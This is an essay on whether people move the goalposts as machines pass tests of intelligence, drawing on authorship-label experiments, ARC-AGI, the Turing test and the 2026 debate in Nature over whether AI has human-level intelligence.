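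Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested both people and machines as judges of style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Judges saw two versions of the story in a given style, one by Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that matched the style better. The percentages below show how often they chose GPT-4's.

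| Labels | 556 people | 13 AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The bias also appeared in a second study, in which 14 models judged their own and one another's stories. A language model presumably has no pride in being human to protect, and Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up the prejudice from human culture during training. If so, a judge can be biased without feeling threatened, and some people may have picked up the prejudice the same way, from films and jokes about cold, mechanical computers. It may still have started with people who felt threatened.

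The figure for people probably overstates their prejudice, because the human label named Queneau, who invented these exercises. Readers who believed he wrote a version had some reason to think it fit the style. Haverals and Martin later tried plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with AI models. The models' bias stayed much the same, which doesn't show how much of people's bias came from Queneau's name.

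### Whether it is a bias to prefer human work

Abel and Johnson had 654 Americans read the first half of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half the readers learnt that ChatGPT was the author, while the others assumed it was Brown. Of all the participants, 36.6 per cent said they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, 81.1 per cent said they would do so because human writing is more meaningful, 63.9 per cent because they care about writers' livelihoods, and 32.5 per cent because they have ethical or environmental concerns about AI.

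These reasons don't have to involve a mistake about the story. Someone who buys a handmade bowl because she likes to think of the potter at work knows that a factory bowl would hold just as much. Anthropocentric bias means applying a human standard without a reason, but she has a reason. A reader who wants to know that a real person went through what a poem describes also has one, so an "AI" label gives him relevant information.

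The preference becomes a bias when it affects an unrelated judgment. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers found the story more predictable if they thought ChatGPT had written it, although they had all read the same text up to the same point. Participants in the slogan experiment rated creativity and persuasiveness. Some definitions of creativity refer to the maker, so a lower creativity rating may be defensible. A lower persuasiveness rating is harder to defend, since people who see a slogan on a poster don't usually know who wrote it.

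One could object that a label is evidence about quality. In 2023 a story by ChatGPT was likely to be worse than one by an acclaimed novelist, so a reader who learned that a chatbot wrote a story might reasonably suspect clichés that she had missed. This would justify some penalty where quality is hard to see, but the penalty ought to shrink as the systems improve. If it stays the same when readers who don't know the author can find no difference, it will look much more like prejudice.

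People also acted less on their preference than they said they would. Abel and Johnson let readers give up part of a 50-cent bonus, or do a few minutes of typing, to read the end of the story. The label made no significant difference to what they offered, even among those who said they valued human writing more. The sums were small and the readers were already in the middle of the story, so bookshop customers may behave differently. Still, some of the low ratings may reflect what people think they ought to say about AI.

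These experiments show that many people have a mild prejudice against machine work, but none of them studied people who had said that machines would never write a good story and then had to explain one away. A 6 per cent penalty could tip a close judgment, but it doesn't explain how people came to see championship chess as mere computation rather than a sign of genius. To test whether people change their standards because a machine has met them, researchers would have to ask the same people for their standards before and after that happens.

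### Lost mystery

Turing offered a different explanation in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He thought that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

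Turing followed this with a small experiment in which one person plays chess against another person and also against a "paper machine", somebody who chooses moves by following written rules. He had tried something like it, and said that the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent was which. The person who wrote the rules would be able to tell and, by Turing's account, would be less inclined to see intelligence in the moves.

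Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar observation in 1966 when he published ELIZA. Once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer sees a collection of procedures he could have written. Kasparov had this experience when he learnt that Deep Blue had simply calculated the pawn sacrifice that had impressed him.

These are anecdotes, but they fit Turing's explanation better than the threat explanation. Kasparov had strong reason to feel threatened in 1996 and 1997, yet he overrated the machine while he was losing games to it. Lee Sedol likewise began to call AlphaGo creative after it made a move he hadn't expected, in a match he was losing.

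Neural networks fit Turing's explanation less well. Nobody can say in detail why a language model wrote a particular sentence, so on his account people should be strongly tempted to see intelligence in it. Many are, but others dismiss it. Monin told Simmons that each new advance brought the refrain that this was "just mimicry and pattern matching". He replied that humans also learn by imitation and rely on plenty of faulty shortcuts. A rough idea of how a language model works may be enough to remove the mystery, although few people who have a rough idea of how brains work conclude that other humans aren't intelligent.

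The label experiments don't fit the lost-mystery explanation well either. Readers gave text lower ratings when it was labelled as written by ChatGPT, even though the label contained no information about how ChatGPT chose the words.

Losing the mystery is a poor reason to withdraw credit from a machine. An explanation can reveal a real weakness. If we discover that a machine's answers come from a stored list, we know that it will fail on questions that aren't on the list. But an explanation can also raise our opinion of a machine. Once Neel Nanda and colleagues had found the trigonometric method in their small network, they could predict its behaviour much better and had better grounds for calling it competent.

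Turing headed the passage "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and it isn't clear whether he meant to describe a mistake. He may instead have meant that intelligence is a little like colour, in that being intelligent is partly a matter of striking normal observers as intelligent. This reading helps explain why an average interrogator decides the imitation game. It also implies, oddly, that a machine would stop being intelligent, without having changed, if everyone learnt the rules of its behaviour. The same would be true of us if neuroscience ever discovered the rules of ours.

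### Poor tests

People who use chess or bar examinations to judge whether a machine is intelligent usually do so because a person who does well at them can generally do many other things. The test is a proxy for those other abilities, and it stops working if a machine can pass it without them.

Chess skill was a weaker proxy for intelligence than most people assumed, even in humans. In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chess was a worse proxy in machines, since Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not see the pieces or pick them up. One of its engineers had to sit at the board and move them.

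The roboticist Hans Moravec explained in *Mind Children* (1988) why people might choose such tests. He observed that computers could comparatively easily be made to play checkers or do well in intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so we do them without effort and consider them easy. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is recent and we are bad at it, so it feels difficult and impresses us. If he is right, our sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine, and a critic who picks the most impressive human achievement as a test may have picked one of the easier ones for a machine.

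The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because we notice the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which surprise us, and forget the many that are easy for both or hard for both. The part about vision has also weakened. A program beat the estimated human score at classifying objects in photographs as early as 2015, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But similar gaps keep appearing. Nikolova and colleagues cite a 2026 report that models able to win gold medals in mathematics competitions still could not reliably tell the time.

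If poor tests are the explanation, dropping a test is sensible once a machine passes it without the abilities it was supposed to indicate. People did this with chess, and George Johnson did it with Go when he withdrew his remark about "the real thing".

The explanation doesn't cover every case, because some tests were broad from the start. In the Scientific American article, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman. Nobody can test this, but he is probably right. A current model that can talk about science, draft a will and translate speech has many of the abilities that chess was supposed to be a proxy for. The article also notes that the news hardly covered GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test in 2025. Someone who would have accepted that test as proof in 1995 but dismisses it now can't justify the change by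 saying that Deep Blue could only play chess.

*How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* argues that people also revise the idea of intelligence in the machines' favour, shrinking it to the tasks AI can do. Companies advertise their models' results in law school admission tests and advanced placement exams, while schools and universities are giving up such tests because they measure human ability badly. Game-playing programs have similarly reduced "play" to making legal moves in order to win. Companies do have good reason to choose standards their products meet. But the exams also support the poor-test explanation. If an exam measures students badly, it is no surprise that passing it tells us little about a machine, and critics who say so are not changing their standards.

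### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series is an example of people replacing a test in public. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in his essay *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because enough programming or training data can produce almost any amount of skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. His test consisted of coloured-grid puzzles, as does ConceptARC, which others later based on it. Every puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so practice on old puzzles should help only a little.

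Early language models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent, using a large amount of computing. Chollet and colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, the next spring. By then they also knew of a flaw in the original that was unrelated to o3. In a 2020 contest, programs that simply tried huge numbers of possible rules had together solved about half of the hidden puzzles.

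Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3 per cent on the new set in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had already introduced another version in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal as well as how to win. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game at launch, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

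Which of the two scores is fairer depends on what the adaptation did. People play these games on a screen, which suits their eyes and hands. If the adapted setup only presented the games in a form the model could handle equally well, it removed an auxiliary factor, and the 100 per cent is the fairer measure of what the model can learn. If it also told the model how to explore an unknown game, it supplied part of the ability being tested. In either case, machines failed ARC-AGI-3 for less than a year.

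Machines score near zero on each new version at launch because the designers choose tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. It would be simple to make a series of tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, and we would fail it. A score of 1 per cent therefore shows that a gap exists somewhere, not that machines have only a hundredth of our ability to learn.

### Three checks for an honest revision

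Someone who replaces a test after a machine has passed it may be correcting an error or avoiding an unwelcome result. It is hard to know another person's motives, but we can look at the new standard itself. A revision is likely to be honest if it passes these checks:

1. There is a reason for the new standard that would be just as good if no machine had met the old one.
2. The critic applies the standard to people as well.
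3. The critic says in advance what would satisfy it.

A revision can fail these checks and still be correct. Runco added intention to the definition of creativity because of AI, but intention may still belong there. Passing the checks also doesn't make a standard good, since someone could announce in advance that only beings who can whistle are intelligent, give a reason unrelated to machines, and accept that some people don't qualify.

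Critics most often neglect the requirement to say what would satisfy their standard. People can become more exact when money is at stake. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on when such systems are achieved. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement that this had happened. Scientific American points out that the agreement leaves open how the experts will decide.

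#### Chess

There was a good independent reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. Skill at chess is a weak guide to a person's other abilities. Anyone could have learned this without building a computer, and Polanyi and Dreyfus had objected to the test in their own ways long before 1997. The same reason applies when we judge people, since we don't conclude that a grandmaster would make a good doctor.

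Critics were worse at naming another test that would satisfy them. Johnson did name one, Go, and when AlphaGo won he admitted he had been wrong about it. Hofstadter had also committed himself in advance and changed his mind just as openly. Those who only said that Deep Blue wasn't *really* thinking gave no test that a later machine could pass.

Nobody requires a human chess champion to win in an approved way, so the way Deep Blue won is no reason to deny that it was good at chess.

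#### ARC-AGI

Chollet gave his reason for distrusting skill as a measure of intelligence in 2019, when machines were failing his puzzles, and the 2020 contest exposed the flaw in the first set. The designers also test the puzzles on people, and for ARC-AGI-2 they kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The average person they tested got about 60 per cent right, so requiring a near-perfect score from a machine would hold it to a stricter standard than most people meet.

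They also published a target. For the first two versions, ARC Prize offered its grand prize to an open system that scored 85 per cent within a limit on computing. In December 2024 Chollet said the whole series would end, and general intelligence would have arrived, when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This commits him to a standard that could be met, because people could look for such tasks and find none. But the standard is demanding, since a machine could be better than us at nearly everything and still fail because of a few odd weaknesses, just as a person with excellent judgment might be fooled by an optical illusion that doesn't fool a camera. Meeting the standard would be a reasonable sign that no important gap is left, but a machine shouldn't have to meet it to count as having any intelligence.

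The ARC-AGI revisions were well justified, more so than those in chess. The designers said, correctly, that the old puzzles no longer distinguished the systems they wanted to compare. They never said that a machine that solved those puzzles had not really solved them.

#### Mathematical proof

Those who want a proof to give understanding also have an independent reason, since Tymoczko and Thurston defended this standard decades before any AI proof. Tymoczko applied it to Appel and Haken, and Thurston applied it to himself, but the profession as a whole did not apply it to people. A mathematician who now asks for understanding should be willing to give less credit for a human proof that nobody can explain. Tao at least proposes to change how his colleagues award credit in general.

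Tao also wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, and his five stages are a fairly exact account of what an unexplained proof lacks. A machine could meet most of them by writing an exposition that mathematicians learn from and use. The medallists' declaration is less definite. If an idea becomes "fully alive" only when human mathematicians develop it, no machine can satisfy the standard by its own work, however clearly it explains itself. That may be a reasonable statement of what mathematicians want from their subject, but it fails the last check as a standard for whether a machine has mathematical ability.

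## Is the charge of bias sound? The argument premise by premise

A critic who changed standards for a bad reason may still be right about the machine. To show that critics are biased, one has to show that they judge machines wrongly, as well as that they revised their standards. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), written by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist and published in *Nature* in February, makes that case. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes the paper's conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", at least by reasonable standards and for anyone who avoids "anthropocentric biases".

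With the charge of bias spelt out, the argument runs like this:

1. We judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. The best machines now say and do things that would earn a person that judgment.
3. Like evidence deserves like verdicts.
4. So those machines are intelligent too.
5. People who denied that machines had some ability have repeatedly turned out to be wrong.
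6. So anyone who still denies that machines are intelligent is biased.

The first four lines update Turing's reply to Jefferson. The last is stronger than Chen and colleagues need, since they can call particular objections biased, such as the demand that a mind have a body, without calling everyone who disagrees biased. But some people do hold it or something close to it. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion of the commentary on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter wrote that if we gave up our anthropocentric biases, we would accept that machines had passed the Turing test and lay Searle's Chinese room to rest.

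### A game that GPT-4.5 won

Chen and colleagues rely on three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of Turing's test. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. In February, Chen and colleagues credited the best models with the lower two tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later arguably reaches the highest, at least within mathematics.

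The evidence on conversation is now quite good. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the person in 73 per cent of its games, and Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. In later fifteen-minute games, they also picked GPT-5 at least 50 per cent of the time.

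GPT-4.5 owed much of its success to a prompt that told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With a plainer prompt, which told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information, it won only 36 per cent of its games. Interrogators therefore identified it correctly 64 per cent of the time, which still beats Turing's forecast that by 2000 they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. But ELIZA, the keyword program from 1966, won 23 per cent, and neither the students nor the online workers were significantly better at spotting ELIZA than at spotting GPT-4.5 with the plainer prompt.

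GPT-4.5 scores close to ELIZA unless it is told to use slang, and that instruction doesn't make it more intelligent, so the score must depend heavily on manner. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and they most often explained their verdicts by a witness's style. Benjamin Bergen himself concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". A win does show that GPT-4.5 can hold an ordinary conversation, since slang alone would not have made ELIZA win. But Chen and colleagues have to rely mainly on the expert tier for evidence of general intelligence.

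### Benchmarks and general intelligence

Critics attacked the expert tier too. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they grant that models do well on benchmarks, but argue that companies increasingly train them on the benchmark questions or close imitations. The models then do worse, they say, in real settings that differ only slightly from the test.

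They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds then sorted pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons have general intelligence. Their ability is narrow, but we find out how narrow by giving them other tasks, which means collecting more behaviour. The example is a reason not to judge an animal or a machine by one kind of task, but Chen and colleagues appeal to many kinds.

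An experiment on news sources is more damaging to the charge of bias. Quattrociocchi and others asked people and language models to rate the reliability of various sources, and the final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to answer confidently anyway. We would criticize a journalist for the same habit, so it isn't biased to criticize a model for it.

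It also weakens the commentary's reply about "hallucination", in which models state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and are often sure of them. A commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are "completely unpredictable". That phrase is too strong, but researchers can test the general point by checking how often a model is right when its answer expresses certainty.

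Other parts of the reply are outdated or were never very relevant. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI solutions to Erdős's problems as fast recombination of known techniques. That was a fair description of most such solutions in early 2026, but it is hard to defend for the results that followed. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That figure concerns what firms manage to do with AI, and the gain can be small even if the AI is highly capable.

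The most interesting complaint from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is that the optimists have changed the definition of artificial general intelligence. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that researchers understood artificial general intelligence in roughly this way for years, until some people began to equate it with high benchmark scores. If so, this revision favours machines and deserves the same suspicion as the others. But Legg and Hutter's definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets no pass mark. Anyone who uses it to argue that machines fall short of people has to compare the two across many environments, which the reply doesn't do.

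The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues more narrowly on his blog that language models decide legal cases like law students rather than judges, because they are trained on words alone and judges' written opinions often leave out their real reasons, including their views on policy. This is a claim about a training method, and another commenter objects that such a model would be ignorant rather than unintelligent. The objection seems right, because a bright student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistakes. Leiter's claim may also be too strong, because scholars often infer judges' unstated reasons from patterns in their decisions, and a model could look for the same patterns.

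### Which abilities count

Whether machines behave as intelligently as people depends on what counts as intelligent behaviour. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system, one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them, but not perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

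In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the definition. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" tasks just means tasks that need intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because a good imitation would meet it, as pyrite meets a definition of gold as a yellowish metal. And he thinks it describes what usually follows from intelligence, not intelligence itself, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

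The charge of circularity is fair against the one-line definition, but not against the list of fields that accompanies it. People could tell gold from pyrite by its weight and its reaction to acid long before anybody knew about atomic numbers, because they only needed a test that pyrite would fail. Chen and colleagues likewise need tests that an imitation would fail, rather than an account of the essence of intelligence. That is a more modest demand than Feser's, though "almost all cognitive tasks" doesn't meet it by itself.

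The definition causes more trouble when Chen and colleagues discuss bodies. Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body, which Chen and colleagues call an anthropocentric bias that people seem to apply only to AI. They argue that we would attribute intelligence to an alien who spoke to us by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

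Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, and humans can control their limbs. They could answer that moving an arm isn't a cognitive task, but then somebody has to decide which human abilities are cognitive, which raises Feser's question about that word again. Another commenter, Will Conner, objects that Hawking did have a body. He adds that people who stress bodies usually do so because they think an intelligent creature has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Many of them call some molluscs intelligent, so they can hardly be requiring a human body.

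Conner is right that this isn't anthropocentric, because the reason given applies to every candidate. But it supports requiring feedback, not limbs. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again gets feedback from something outside itself. Whether that is enough depends on the ability, and it wouldn't be enough for nursing.

Autonomy raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues admit that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but argue that intelligence doesn't require it. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers only when asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system would have to work out what was worth doing. If a person always does that part, the generality belongs to the person. On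 this view, the oracle is a poor comparison because people thought a god with purposes of his own spoke through it.

Another commenter answers that models already set themselves smaller goals when they reason at length, keep track of them and go back when they reach a dead end. They may lack larger goals for commercial reasons, because companies don't want products that choose their own. This reply accounts for much of what people mean by initiative. An employee who never picks her own projects is still intelligent if she can take a vague instruction and work out everything it requires. But the objection does affect who gets the credit, because a questioner who does the hard work of finding a good question contributes some of the intelligence in the answer. The same is true when the assistant is human.

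P. D. Magnus (2026), in *Turing cycles*, thinks the commentary's question is the problem. He describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. He points out that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat such a collection as one thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that the familiar graphs of intelligence rising exponentially make sense only if intelligence has a single scale. Magnus also thinks the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term many people use for something far beyond human ability.

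Chen and colleagues can reply that many useful words are vague, and that we still recognise clear cases of general intelligence, such as people, and of its absence, such as pocket calculators. But those cases don't tell us how to classify a current model, which can prove theorems that no person could and fail at things a child does easily. If Magnus is right, the denial that machines have human-level intelligence is no better defined than the claim that they do. Critics and defenders would both do better to argue about one ability at a time.

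### What its history tells us about a machine

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that we infer other people's intelligence only partly from their behaviour. In a comment that appeared on both blogs, he says that we each start from our own case and credit others with intelligence when we have good reason to think they produce their answers in something like the way we do. We have excellent evidence of this when a normal human brain produces an answer without help from a phone. A computer that gives the same answer did not grow up or go to school, and a large team of engineers built it to give such answers. Maudlin considers it "proper confirmation-theoretic reasoning", not a bias, to take this into account.

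Maudlin compares the case to buying fruit. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that people have been making imitation apples and that some may be in the shop, a glance is no longer enough. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien that had evolved than a computer that behaved the same way, so he is not prejudiced in favour of flesh.

This is a serious objection to equal treatment. It accepts that like evidence deserves like verdicts but denies that the evidence is alike, because the same words can be better evidence from one source than from another. We already reason this way about people. A fluent answer in French is weaker evidence that the speaker knows the language if we know they learnt that one sentence by heart.

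Maudlin goes further, though. Another commenter asked whether he would ever count a machine that worked very differently from us as intelligent on its results alone, however good they were. "Of course not", he replied, because a look-up table could in principle give the same results. He considers it irrelevant that nobody could build the table, since he is arguing about what intelligence is. But he also says that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of what we observe. Feasibility matters in that kind of inference, so we don't have to rule out a table that nobody could build.

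The comparison with fruit also makes origins look more important than they may be. Whether an apple *grew* is by definition a question about its past, but a laboratory could test whether it is nourishing without knowing where it came from. Maudlin would have to show that intelligence is more like having grown than like being nourishing. The shopper can also cut the apple open. Researchers can now look inside neural networks, as they did when they found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT, and what they find can strengthen or weaken the case for a network's intelligence, whatever its history.

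### An examination with leaked answers

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much a candidate's history can matter. Suppose that half the candidates for an examination are competent in the subject. Nine in ten competent candidates pass, and one in twenty incompetent ones gets through by luck. The probability that someone who passed is competent is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

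Now suppose that the answers leaked beforehand, so that 60 per cent of incompetent candidates pass. (Some competent candidates who would have failed might pass too, but we can ignore them.) The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

An examiner who is 95 per cent confident in one candidate and 60 per cent confident in another with an identical script is not biased if only the second had seen the answers. Language models are often in the second candidate's position. A commenter on Leiter Reports who works in machine learning describes widespread suspicion that benchmark questions leak into the training data, without anyone necessarily intending to cheat.

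The remedy is to set fresh questions. If incompetent candidates again pass only one time in twenty, a pass is again worth 95 per cent, and anyone who still distrusts the second candidate needs a new reason. The rule does not depend on whether the candidate is human, because a pass by a student who had seen the paper should be discounted just as much.

Maudlin's points about upbringing can also be included in the calculation, as reasons for a lower starting probability. If a critic gives a machine only a 10 per cent chance of being competent, a pass on fresh questions raises this to 67 per cent, and a pass on a second fresh set raises it to 97 per cent. So a reasonable critic can start with strong doubts but can't keep them if the machine continues to pass. The rise to 97 per cent assumes that an incompetent machine that passed the first set is no more likely than any other incompetent machine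 to pass the second. If it passed by a shortcut that works on both sets, the second pass adds little evidence of competence. The examiner should therefore change the kind of question as well as the wording, as researchers did when they shuffled the alphabet in the letter puzzles.

It can be hard to find a test question whose answer an AI could not already have seen. Even a mathematical problem listed as unsolved may have a published solution. After people announced AI solutions to Erdős problems 281, 333, 397 and 1026, others found that the solutions were already in the literature. An overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem, because hundreds of specialists would have noticed it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as clean a test of mathematical competence as anyone could design, although the AI had some guidance from Alpöge.

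The one-in-twenty figure is also easier to justify for people than for machines, given what the work on potemkin understanding suggests about human exams. Researchers have to measure how often incompetent machines pass, for example by giving the exam to machines they know rely on shortcuts.

### "Just" a program

No number of new questions would satisfy Feser, who compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller will never do real magic, however good they become, because sleight of hand can't produce it. He argues that computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so a better program gives only a better imitation. He calls this a "straightforward conceptual point" about the method and doesn't offer it as the best explanation of the evidence.

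In the terms of the examination, Feser gives the machine a starting chance of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A reader asked under his article whether the view rules out any behaviour that we could check, and another replied that Feser's point was about understanding, which no performance could constitute. That position is consistent, but Feser doesn't quite stick to it. He also writes that programs can often be "tripped up", which reveals their lack of understanding. If tripping up is evidence against understanding, then not tripping up must be at least some evidence for it, so he can't count the failures and ignore the successes.

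In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from February 2024, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the broader habit "Justaism", as in "justa next-token predictor" or "justa stochastic parrot". When somebody told him that GPT doesn't interpret sentences but only seems to, he joked that in that case it will only seem to change civilisation. The joke works against people who infer that AI can't have large effects, but not against Feser, who could accept all of those effects.

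Aaronson's more serious challenge, which he discussed in an interview he posted later that year, is that one can describe a brain in the same deflating way, as cells that pass chemical and electrical signals to one another. If that description leaves room for people to think, the corresponding description of a computer leaves room for machines to think. Anyone who disagrees must name some *other* difference. A commenter on his blog summarised the challenge this way, and Aaronson, in *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!*, called it "a superb summary" of his position.

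The challenge exposes a weakness in the comparison with stage magic. A neuron, too, responds to the physical properties of the signals that reach it and not to what they mean. We know that Penn and Teller's methods can't produce magic because we know how the tricks work and what magic would have to be. Nobody knows in comparable detail how a brain produces understanding, so nobody can say with the same confidence which methods couldn't produce it. Feser can answer that the human intellect isn't wholly material, an old view that he defends. This gives Aaronson the difference he asked for, but the argument then depends on a disputed theory of human beings and is no longer as simple as Feser says.

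Searle met the challenge by pointing to the causal powers of the brain, and Penrose by pointing to physics that no computer could simulate. Aaronson himself suggests another difference. A program can be backed up, copied and run again, whereas quantum mechanics may make it impossible to copy a person exactly. He noticed that he never wanted to frame a picture made by AI, because he could always get a thousand others as good by refreshing the page. This difference may be a reason to value people and their choices differently, but it has little bearing on intelligence, since copying a mathematician would not make them worse at mathematics.

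### The record of failed denials

The remaining support for the charge is historical. In the 2024 talk, Aaronson describes people who treated chess as the highest form of human strategy until Deep Blue won. They then said that of course a computer could play chess, but Go was infinitely deeper. After AlphaGo, they said they would take notice only when a machine won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI models reached that standard in 2025. Aaronson predicted that AI of the current kind will match the best humans within years in any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from, except contests designed to tell humans from machines.

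Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Aaronson that he was "rewriting history". Davis remembered that everyone was impressed when Deep Blue won and surprised by AlphaGo. Aaronson replied that he clearly remembered sceptics who belittled each success as soon as it came, but conceded that this didn't describe everyone. They may both be right, because "the sceptics" were never one group. If one person denies that a machine will win at chess, and another says after the win that chess doesn't matter, neither has moved the goalposts.

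The record also contains many denials that held up. Lovelace was right about what people would do with the Analytical Engine, and Dreyfus was right in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. In 2014 some people said that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, a claim that Aaronson, who has little sympathy for the sceptics, calls false. Such cases get left out because once a machine succeeds, people lose interest in a denial that was correct when it was made, and remember it as a mistaken claim that machines would never succeed.

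Enthusiasts have a poor record too. Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and in 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued in the same period. Mathematicians had to wait even longer than chess players for a machine to settle a famous problem like the one solved in 2026. In 1980, somebody who reasoned only from past failures would have concluded that claims *on behalf of* machines always fail. But Simon and Newell turned out to be right about what computers could eventually do. So the history is fairly strong evidence against claims that machines will never do something, but hardly any evidence against claims that they can't do it yet.

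The record also covers only some abilities. Machines have done what critics said they couldn't in chess, Go, proofs and conversation, where people can check the result. Nobody has refuted the claim that a machine can't feel grief when its valves fuse, because nobody knows how to check it. The record makes it reasonable to predict that machines will pass the next test with a clear pass mark, but not that they will turn out to be conscious. A critic who denies only that machines are conscious isn't repeating the mistake of those who doubted Deep Blue.

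Chen and colleagues have a better version of the historical argument, which concerns a single hypothesis. Many critics have said that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues complain that critics narrow this hypothesis each time a model succeeds. For example, a commenter on Leiter Reports argued from statistical theory in early 2026 that such models can fill in between known examples but can't go beyond them, and saw no reason to expect "original proofs, or Eleanor Rigby". Within months models had produced original proofs. He could still say that they won't write an "Eleanor Rigby", but he had ruled out both on the basis of the same theory, so its failure on proofs should make him less sure about songs. Another commenter had already warned him that the theory is hard to apply, because training examples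 have so many dimensions that almost any new input lies beyond the known ones.

However, a hypothesis can be right even if its defenders have had to revise it. Researchers who doubted that KataGo understood Go had to keep finding new rings of stones that beat it, but each time they specified the failure they expected and then looked for it. The parrot hypothesis deserves the complaint only when its defenders respond to each success by saying that the real failure is still to come, without specifying what it is.

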